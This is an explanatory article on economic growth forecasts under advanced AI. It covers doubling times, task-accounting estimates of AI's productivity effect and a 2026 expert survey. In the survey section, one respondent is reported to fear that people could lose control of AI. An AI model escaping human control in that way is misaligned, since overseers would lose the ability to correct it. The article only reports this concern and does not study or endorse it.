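# Economic Growth under Advanced AI and Brain Emulation: From a Few Extra Points a Year to Doubling in Months

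## Growth rates, doubling times and where growth comes from

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what people produce. The usual measure for a country is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services its economy produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the equivalent for the whole world. Statisticians correct both for inflation, and both leave out a good deal, such as unpaid work at home. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out how that rate would change under transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people now do, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A smaller group has asked the same about whole-brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to work as those people would.

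At the low end of their forecasts, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth (a rise from 2% to 3% is one point). At the high end, the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations whose output doubles every month or so. A single model can cover a fair part of that range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, runs three scenarios for the United States through the same equations. By 2030, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth in the mildest scenario, while the economy grows by 15% a year in the most extreme. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, and how much each task gains from it.

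*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the spread of published forecasts to different assumptions about AI's capabilities. AI researchers mostly expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only models of about GPT-4's generation. These assumptions explain much of the gap but probably not all of it, because economists who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about how much the tasks left to people would limit output.

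"Faster growth" can describe two very different economies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes them by whether production still needs human thinking. While it does, AI is a tool, and scarce human work limits how much it can add, so the economy might grow at 3% or 4% instead of 2%. Once production no longer needs people, growth probably accelerates, because machines can then make more machines.

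### What a growth rate amounts to

An economy that grows at a rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Output after one year, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 102.5 |
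| 3.5% | 20 years | 103.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 110 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 130 |
| 100% | 1 year | 200 |
| 409,500% (doubling every month) | 1 month | 409,600 |

The last row is twelve doublings, a 4,096-fold increase in a year.

Small differences in the growth rate take a generation to show. After 25 years, output is about 1.9 times its starting level at 2.5% growth, 2.4 times at 3.5%, and 3.6 times at 5.3%. Growing at 3.5% instead of 2.5% therefore makes a country about 27% richer by the end of that period, which matters a great deal for pensions and public debt but leaves the country recognisably the same. At 30%, output grows about 700-fold in 25 years. A forecast of 30% growth should include how long it will last, because output only slightly more than doubles in three years at that rate but grows about fourteen-fold in ten.

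It also matters whose growth a forecast covers. Total growth is roughly growth in output per person plus population growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) puts growth in output per person in the richest economies at about 2% a year since 1900. World output grows faster than that because population is rising and poorer countries are catching up. A forecast of 3% therefore means no change if it refers to world output, but growth 50% faster than usual if it refers to American output per person.

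A level effect raises output permanently but growth only temporarily. If AI raises output by 8% over four years and then produces no further increase, growth runs almost two points higher during those years and then returns to its old rate, leaving output permanently 8% above its former path. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, and even a small one eventually raises output more. If growth rises from 2.5% to 3.5% a year, output passes 8% above its former path in about eight years. The two effects look alike in the data over a short period, so an observer cannot tell from a few good years which one is under way.

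### Modest, explosive and hyperbolic growth

Modest growth is growth at rates already familiar in rich countries. In the "modest change" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, American GDP in 2030 is only 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. Davidson's "standard story" is a wider category, ranging from a marked slowdown to growth of around 4% a year.

"Explosive" growth has two meanings that are often confused. The first is a high growth rate. Davidson sets the threshold at growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), from the research institute Epoch AI, tightens this slightly by requiring world output in some year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes a rebound from a war or a pandemic. The 15% growth in the extreme American scenario is also too slow to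 count.

The other use refers to the shape of the curve. Under exponential growth the rate stays the same however large the economy gets. Under hyperbolic growth the rate rises with output, as in

dY/dt = k · Y^c, with c greater than 1

where Y is output, dY/dt is its increase per unit of time and k is a constant. Solve this equation and output reaches infinity at a finite date. If the current growth rate is g, the time left is 1/((c − 1) · g). Take c = 1.5 for illustration. At a growth rate of 0.03% a year the date of infinity lies about 6,700 years off, and it takes 6,000 of those years for growth to climb to 0.3%. The next tenfold rise, to 3%, takes 600 years, and the one after that, to 30%, takes 60.

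Hyperbolic growth can therefore be imperceptibly slow for millennia. The long-run record looks roughly like this. By Davidson's account, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple hyperbolic curve fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE goes to infinity by 2047. No real economy can do that, so the date shows only that the equation must fail before then. Neither sense of "explosive" implies the other. An economy that grows at a steady 30% is explosive by rate but exponential in shape, while the world of 3000 BCE may have been on a hyperbolic path with growth too slow for anyone alive to notice.

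### Where growth comes from

Growth economists write output as the product of a few inputs. A common form is

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is the stock of useful ideas. Economists measure A as total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. The exponent a is about one third, roughly the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

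Machines alone cannot keep such an economy growing. With a at one third, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, and it takes eight times the machines to double output. Each further machine has fewer hands to run it. If people reinvest a constant share of output, capital ends up growing in step with output, and with a constant workforce the growth rate settles at

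growth of output = growth of A / (1 − a)

With ideas improving by 1% a year that comes to 1.5%. With ideas standing still it comes to nothing.

Ideas in turn come from research, and an equation for them that Erdil and Besiroglu and many others use is

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−φ)

R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. If the exponent λ is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because some work is duplicated. If the exponent φ is positive, research has diminishing returns, and each proportional improvement takes more effort than the one before because the easier discoveries have already been made.

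The best-known evidence that φ is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They compared research effort with the resulting progress across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose steeply while progress per researcher fell. In their standard example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

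Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work an estimate of about 0.32 for the ratio λ/φ for TFP in the whole US economy. Steady progress requires R^λ to grow as fast as A^φ, so the growth rate of ideas equals 0.32 times the growth rate of research effort. For TFP to grow 1% a year, research effort must therefore grow about 3% a year. By the time an economy has doubled its TFP, it needs almost nine times the original research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

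A one-time increase in research effort therefore has a level effect. If the number of researchers doubles permanently, this estimate implies that the stock of ideas ends up about 25% higher than it would have been, and growth returns to its earlier rate. The same logic explains why, even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, a result they call surprising. They think this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

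If steady growth has depended on ever more researchers, baseline growth should slow as populations stop growing. Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible unless a new source of research effort emerges. AI that merely held growth at 2% might therefore be making a large difference.

### Why machines do not yet replace workers

How much an economy gains from cheap machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. A bus company with ten buses and ten drivers gains nothing from ten more buses, because there is nobody to drive them. In this case, the elasticity between buses and drivers is zero. If the company could buy longer buses and carry the same passengers with fewer drivers, the elasticity would be above zero, though the company would still need drivers. If the buses drove themselves, they could replace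 drivers completely, and each extra bus would add service.

The effect depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. Below one, the scarce input limits the total, and an input that becomes abundant takes a shrinking share of spending. The production equation above has an elasticity of exactly one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, judge that the elasticity between capital and labour today is not above one. The elasticity between tasks may be lower. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, but note that published estimates fall on both sides of one. Essential tasks that improve slowly are known as weak links, and the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti base a forecast on them.

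### Accumulable inputs

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can use part of what they produce to build more machines. Workers were once accumulable too. In a poor farming society, more output meant more food, more food meant more surviving children, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. Since then, extra output has made people richer and better educated but has not increased their number.

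His explanation fits the steady growth of the last century well. It is less certain for the distant past, where the data are poor and most economists prefer an account with a single jump around the Industrial Revolution.

The ability to multiply workers matters so much because of increasing returns, which means that doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Doubling the number of factories and workers would double output even with the same ideas, because two factories can use the same design. Any improvement in ideas would raise output further. Firms can use output to build more factories, but as long as they cannot make more workers the same way, the feedback loop from output to inputs is incomplete. An AI system that does a worker's job, or an emulation of that worker, would complete the loop, because it is a product and a firm can order another.

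If machines can replace workers, the exponent on inputs that can be accumulated rises from about one third to nearly one. Trammell and Korinek set it at 0.95 and assign the remaining 0.05 to land and other natural resources, which earn less than 5% of income and cannot be manufactured. The growth formula divides the rate at which ideas improve by one minus the exponent, so the divisor falls from two thirds to 0.05. Ideas improving by 1% a year then produce 20% growth instead of 1.5%, even if research does not speed up.

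If part of the extra output also funds more research, the growth rate itself rises. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth becomes hyperbolic when the exponent on accumulable inputs plus the ratio λ/φ exceeds one. That sum is about 0.65 today (0.33 + 0.32) and would be 1.27 (0.95 + 0.32) if workers were replaceable. Ideas would still get harder to find, but not fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

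All of these results depend on machines replacing people across the board, and partial replacement gives much weaker results. Trammell and Korinek model a case in which robots can build robots but consumer goods still need human labour, with an elasticity of substitution between robots and labour below one. The stock of robots grows rapidly but consumption does not, because the supply of human labour limits the production of consumer goods.

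The effects of automating research alone are also uncertain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats AI research labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so every gain in efficiency enlarges the research workforce. With computing power held constant, progress accelerates without limit only if λ is larger than φ. The economy-wide ratio of 0.32 is well below that threshold, but it describes TFP across all industries, and the ratio for AI software could be quite different.

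*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that even if human labor is fully replaced, physical capital such as computing hardware and robots will still be scarce, and will limit output in place of human thinking. Growth can then be no faster than factories can produce these machines.

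## Forecasts of a few tenths of a point: counting the tasks AI can do

The lowest forecasts come from economists who take AI roughly as it exists, estimate how much it saves on work people already do, and add up the savings over about ten years. They leave out machines that replace workers altogether. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and note that most studies of AI and productivity use it. Most other versions start from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in 2024. He estimates that AI will add about 0.07 points a year to TFP growth. Researchers using nearly the same formula have since reached figures ten and fifteen times as high.

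### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu starts with the share of the economy's work that AI could do, which economists call exposure. He takes it from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks in each occupation GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it. The exposed tasks make up 19.9% of GDP.

Only some of the tasks AI can do are worth automating. To estimate that share, Acemoglu uses Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, software that interprets images. They estimated that at current costs American firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Applying that share to AI in general leaves tasks that account for 4.6% of GDP.

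The third number is the saving in labour costs on each of those tasks. Acemoglu puts it at 27%, the average of the results of two studies. In one, people given ChatGPT finished writing assignments 40% faster, and in the other, an AI assistant raised the output of customer service staff by 14%. Labour accounts for only 57% of the cost of these tasks, which also use offices and equipment, so a 27% saving on labour cuts their total cost by about 15%.

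Multiplying the four together gives the ten-year gain in TFP:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

That is 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 points a year.

Acemoglu then lowers this estimate because the early experiments covered work that is fairly easy for an AI to learn. He expects AI to save less in the many other jobs where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective record of success to learn from. In the 2024 draft, this adjustment reduced the ten-year gain from 0.71% to under 0.55%. Later accounts of the paper differ slightly. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the result at about 0.06 points a year, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at roughly 0.05.

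The ten-year total is easy to mistake for an annual rate. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) warned against this, and its writer added that he would have found 0.71 points a year plausible.

Acemoglu forecasts a larger gain in GDP than in TFP, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because the GDP figure includes the effect of the extra investment that higher TFP brings. Under the growth formula from the previous section, a 0.7% gain in TFP raises output by about 1.1%, the bottom of his range.

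### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If an activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by that activity's share of total costs times the proportional saving. With many activities, the gains add up:

growth of TFP = s₁ · c₁ + s₂ · c₂ + s₃ · c₃ + …

where each s is a cost share and each c the saving on that activity.

Suppose an economy spends 5% of its resources on handling invoices, and software cuts the resources needed by 20%. This frees 1% of the economy's resources to make other things, so output rises by about 1% if market prices reflect what resources are worth in other uses. An economist can estimate this gain without knowing who sends invoices to whom or how firms reorganise afterwards, because these details barely change the total when the saving is small.

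Changes in spending shares matter when the saving is large. Once invoices cost almost nothing, they no longer make up 5% of spending, and making them even cheaper frees very little. If nobody wants more invoices, the economy can save at most the 5 units it used to spend on them. The same constraint limits growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, even when productivity on some tasks is unlimited. If cheap invoices could replace other work, the gain would be larger. The theorem therefore works better for Acemoglu's inputs, a 15% saving on under 5% of the economy, than for some of the figures that later researchers put into it.

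### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and Acemoglu's labour share but changed the other three numbers:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's result.

Aghion and Bunel's largest change is to exposure, which they triple to 60%. They take this figure from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of individual tasks. This change is also their least secure, because the study did not measure shares of GDP, so they have to assume that exposed work is spread fairly evenly across industries.

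Their case for a higher profitable share is stronger. The 23% holds only if AI never gets cheaper, but computing costs have recently fallen by about 22% a year. Svanberg and colleagues themselves project that the share would reach around 50% within ten years at that pace, and about 80% if costs halved every year.

For the saving per task, they add a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow. They also use a later result from the customer service study, where the gain grew to about 25% after a few months. Together, these changes raise the average saving from 27% to 40%.

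Using the lowest published value for every input gives 0.07 points a year, and using the highest gives 1.24. This puts Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom of the range that Aghion and Bunel consider defensible.

They also try a method that does not count tasks. If AI boosts productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, labour productivity growth rises by 1.3 points a year. If it matches the American computer boom of 1996–2007, the increase is 0.8 points. Both figures are based on what major technologies added in the past, and applying them to AI assumes that it belongs in the same class.

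*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses the same task ratings as Acemoglu but finds 40% of labour income exposed, about twice his figure. The estimates differ because Arnon and Acemoglu interpret the rating scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands by how much of the work AI could do, then scored the bands 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle band, scored 0.5, covers tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu takes the score to mean exactly half and leaves the band out, because he counts only tasks above half. Arnon includes it at a weight of 70% and raises the weight of the next band from 75% to 95%. Arnon's reading is closer to how the bands were defined, so Acemoglu's 20% looks too low even for the AI of 2023.

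Arnon estimates that AI could do about 76% of the work in office and administrative support, but 9% in construction and under 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. This share is highest for workers around the 80th percentile of earnings, and lower for higher earners such as executives, athletes and medical specialists.

Despite the higher exposure, Arnon's forecast stays low because he keeps the 23% profitable share as his starting point and assumes savings of only 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades. He bases the timing on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which 40% to 50% of workers were using ten years after it reached the mass market. On a similar path, AI added 0.01 points to TFP growth in 2025 and will add 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution then shrinks because firms have fewer profitable uses left to adopt.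 Output is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI. Growth remains just under 0.04 points a year higher, because the industries most exposed to AI were already improving faster than others and come to make up more of the economy.

The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) also starts from task savings, exposure and likely adoption, but adds them up through a model of many industries that buy from one another. It can therefore account for AI helping some industries much more than others. If software gets cheaper while care homes do not, care homes take up a growing share of spending, and their slow productivity growth holds down the average. The paper's main estimates are that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

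The two ranges describe the same forecast. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, so it also includes the effect of extra machines. A column by the OECD team, *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), multiplies TFP gains by 1.5 to convert them to labour productivity gains. Comparing Acemoglu's TFP figure with someone else's labour productivity figure therefore exaggerates the gap by half. On the common measure, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put Acemoglu's forecast at 0.1 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's at about 1. A later OECD estimate, cited by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI.

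### Measuring the time people save

All these forecasts take the saving per task from a handful of experiments in a few occupations. In November 2025 Anthropic tried to measure this saving across the whole economy. Its researchers took 100,000 conversations between users and its AI model, Claude, and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and using Claude saved about 80% of that time. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports.

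The researchers matched the conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks, weighted each task by the wages paid for it, and assumed no gain for tasks missing from the sample. They estimate that if the whole economy adopts current models over ten years, annual growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points for labour productivity and 1.1 points for TFP. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so its growth rate would roughly double.

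The 80% figure is considerably less certain than the experiments it replaces. Claude has no data on the time people spend checking and correcting its work after a conversation ends. Controlled trials of AI tools have found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases people took longer with AI. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations, and Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But that test covered only one occupation and did not measure how much time people save by using Claude.

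*AI Economics* (2026) puts Acemoglu's and Anthropic's numbers into one formula, but seems to overstate the role of the saving per task by attributing the entire gap to it. A factor of about two and a half comes from the amount of work affected. Anthropic's result implies that Claude speeds up work worth roughly 11% of the wage bill, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6% of GDP, because Anthropic assumes universal adoption and doesn't exclude unprofitable uses. The remaining factor of six does come from the saving per task, but partly because the two calculate that saving differently. Acemoglu multiplies by the fraction of cost saved, 0.27, while Anthropic uses the logarithm of the speed-up. Under Anthropic's method, a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as ln 5, or 1.6, which is twice the fraction of time saved, 0.8.

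The logarithm is correct if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so that a task keeps its share of spending however cheap it becomes. With an 80% saving on 11% of work, productivity then rises by about 20% over ten years. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, it rises by about 14%, and if tasks cannot replace one another at all, by 10%. The same measured time savings could therefore add from 0.9 to 1.8 points a year, depending on the elasticity. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge part of this problem, warning that the tasks Claude speeds up least could become bottlenecks.

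Anthropic itself soon lowered the estimate. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) measured how often Claude succeeded at what users asked in conversations from November 2025, and found that it succeeded less often at more complex work. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026), allowing for failures reduces the 1.8 points to 1.2 for people using Claude's website and app, and to 1.0 for firms that build Claude into their software, where the tasks are harder. The Decoder's title, *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, fits only the second reduction well, as the first is a cut of one third.

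Success rates can improve with practice. In a follow-up report, Anthropic (March 2026) found that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often. The sample does not establish whether they improved with experience or were better at such work from the start.

The table keeps the three measures apart. "About" marks a conversion from TFP to labour productivity, or the reverse.

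| Estimate | TFP growth, points a year | Labour productivity growth, points a year | Level of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, next ten years | 0.05–0.07 | about 0.1 | 1.1–1.6% higher after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, tasks, ten years | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) | about 1.0 | not given |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies, ten years | not given | 0.8–1.3 | not given |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024, ten years | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 | not given |
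| OECD, 2025, most exposed countries, as cited by Karger and colleagues | not given | 0.4–1.3 | not given |
| Arnon, US | 0.2 at the 2032 peak, later under 0.04 | not given | 1.5% higher by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Anthropic, November 2025, US, ten years | 1.1 | 1.8 | not given |
| Anthropic, January 2026, US, ten years | about 0.6–0.7 | 1.0–1.2 | not given |

Anthropic's revised figures are close to Aghion and Bunel's, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the inputs are quite different. Aghion and Bunel use a moderate saving on a large part of the economy, while Anthropic uses a very large saving on a small part.

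Jonathan Haskel instead treats AI as an investment by firms in software, data and research, and projects its contribution from the record of earlier investment of that kind. In a 2026 talk for MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, he estimated that AI would add up to 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe. His estimate does not depend on ratings of tasks, but it assumes that AI will follow the pattern of ordinary software.

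Of the four inputs, the saving per task has changed the most since 2024, and its new value is based on the weakest measurements. Estimates of exposure have doubled or tripled, but mostly because researchers reinterpreted the old ratings or chose another study. Arnon was still using ratings of GPT-4 in September 2025. For the profitable share, forecasts still use the original 23%, extrapolate from it, or leave the share out. This share might be the most useful of the four to measure again, because it depends directly on prices that have changed and nobody has yet estimated it for language models.

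### What the method cannot show

Almost everything in the table is a level effect, although dividing a ten-year gain by ten makes it look like a lasting increase in the growth rate. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, and Arnon expects it to fade during the 2030s.

No choice of inputs can make Acemoglu's version of the formula produce explosive growth. If AI could do every task in the economy, profitably and at no cost, the first three numbers would all be one and the ten-year gain would equal the labour share, 57%, or about 4.6% a year. Hulten's theorem would no longer be a good approximation for a change that large. The formula has this ceiling because it leaves out the two feedback loops that higher forecasts depend on, machines that build more machines and research that speeds up further research.

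These forecasts also leave out new products and new ways of working. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with all the machines lined up along a single rotating shaft. Productivity rose sharply only when small motors let each machine stand wherever it was most useful, which made the assembly line possible. An economist in 1900 who multiplied factory power's share of costs by the expected saving on power would have missed most of the gain.

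Some of the omitted effects could make the estimates too high. Arnon notes that AI might reduce the quality of what people produce and could either help or hurt innovation. Aghion and Bunel worry that the few large firms that already control the data and computing power AI needs could keep new competitors out, as they think happened after the computer boom. They still regard 0.68 as arguably a lower bound, because AI could raise growth permanently by helping to produce ideas. But they expect practical delays there too, since people must still test in a laboratory the millions of new materials an AI system can propose.

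The assumption that AI capabilities stay fixed is the most vulnerable to new developments. Anthropic's calculation holds Claude at its late-2025 level for ten years. Its researchers think that unlikely, so they call the result an exercise rather than a prediction. Acemoglu's inputs are older than Anthropic's. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of general abilities on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. A higher score does not translate directly into more exposed tasks or larger savings, but it would be surprising if neither had risen.

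Acemoglu presents 0.07 as a forecast for the next ten years, so he is claiming, perhaps wrongly, that most of the decade's gains will come from tasks and savings like those in the early studies. The forecast is conditional on AI working by making existing tasks cheaper. He does not estimate what AI able to do most human work would add, and the calculation gives no reason to think the answer would be small. He also does not rule out gains from new kinds of work for people. MIT quotes him asking where those will come from and answering, "I don't think we know those yet".

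## What economists and AI experts expect: the 2026 forecasting survey

Any forecast of growth under AI combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how much that will affect growth. Karger and colleagues, a team from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, tried to separate the two by asking people how fast they expect the American economy to grow, and how fast it would grow at each of three levels of AI progress. Most economists who answered expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, yet their median growth forecast is 2.5% a year. Their median forecast for mid-century is only 3.5% a year even if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

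### Five groups and three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the American public, and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". The questions took about eight hours to answer. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, while members of the public received a flat $30 or $40.

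Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 2.5% are in the final sample: 69 economists, 27 company employees and 25 policy researchers. Of the economists, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on AI. Only two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Participating economists were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent. This changed the results little, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, and people willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI may well think about AI differently from those who didn't take part.

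The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student does, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

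In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days and outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. It can also write a Pulitzer-quality book and negotiate its publishing contract. Robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person at using it. The scenarios do not specify how much firms use these abilities, and the instructions warned that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay adoption. A growth forecast for the rapid scenario therefore depends partly on the respondent's own guess about adoption. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%.

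### The growth forecasts

The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP, in percent. The brackets contain the medians of the respondents' 10th and 90th percentiles. A respondent whose 90th percentile is 5.5% sees a 10% chance that growth will exceed 5.5%. For the "Overall" forecasts, respondents assumed no particular scenario.

| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
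|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 (0.4–5.0) | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5 (1.2–4.4) | 3.7 (2.2–6.5) | 3.0 (1.2–5.3) | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.5 (1.0–5.0) | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4 (1.0–3.9) | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 3.0 (1.0–5.0) | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

The overall forecasts are close to the recent American growth rate of 2.4%, but higher than most comparable forecasts. Of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, eight put growth in 2025–2029 at around 2%. They found only two for the late 2040s, of 1.3% and 1.6%, well below the economists' 2.5%. The economists might therefore expect AI to offset a slowdown that would otherwise occur.

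Economists' forecasts of TFP growth also fit the estimates made by counting tasks. They expect 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.1%. If AI explained the whole difference, it would be adding 0.4 percentage points a year, which is within the OECD team's range of 0.25 to 0.6.

In the rapid scenario, the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s approaches the 4.1% average of the post-war boom of 1951–1973, even though they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. They expect labour productivity to grow by 4% a year, about twice its recent rate.

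These forecasts would not capture a level effect confined to the 2030s. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the 2025–2029 forecasts cover only the years before AI reaches that stage, and the next forecasts start in 2045.

The medians also don't show that some respondents expect much faster growth. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, and a quarter put their 90th percentile at about 16% or higher. No group's median is near 30%. But the survey did not cover outcomes beyond the 90th percentile, so the answers of a respondent who saw a 5% chance of 30% growth might barely reflect that belief.

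### Why most respondents expect modest growth

Karger and colleagues used a language model to find common themes in respondents' written explanations of their forecasts, then checked the results by hand. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason capable AI would raise growth only modestly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. One economist expected little change by 2030 because "Power plants and robots need to be built first".

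Many also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so. Superforecasters relied on past growth rates more than on any other argument. AI policy researchers wrote more often than other groups about an investment bubble, in which disappointing results would make it hard for AI firms to raise money.

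Delays in construction and adoption are a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030. They explain low forecasts for the late 2040s less well, because by then firms in the rapid scenario would have had about fifteen years to adopt AI that does most tasks as cheaply as a person. Forecasters who expect low growth in that period need a reason for it to stay modest after adoption. Some economists argued, according to Karger and colleagues' summary of the survey, that the gains would be smaller in industries where human labour remains a bottleneck.

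Several explanations were about how official statistics would record the gains. One economist pointed out that data centres count as capital, so much of AI's contribution would appear in labour productivity but not in TFP. Another expected measured TFP to look low at first, because firms must retrain staff and redesign their work, and national accounts do not treat this spending as investment. The same economist expected measured TFP to rise later, when these changes started to raise output.

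Some respondents gave low forecasts for the rapid scenario because they thought AI could have large effects that reduce growth. One economist feared that people could lose control of AI or use it to make biological weapons, and that the resulting destruction could bring growth down to zero. Others mentioned social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work. The median combines these answers with those of people who expect slow adoption.

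The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. Karger and colleagues report that some also questioned whether American GDP would still be a useful measure, wondering whether it would count production in space and whether the United States would still exist.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Before the survey results came out, Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compared fourteen published forecasts, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 points to the 30 points in a model by Epoch AI. He concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On his account, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and less over its present economic effect, how quickly firms will adopt it, and how well its services can replace those of people.

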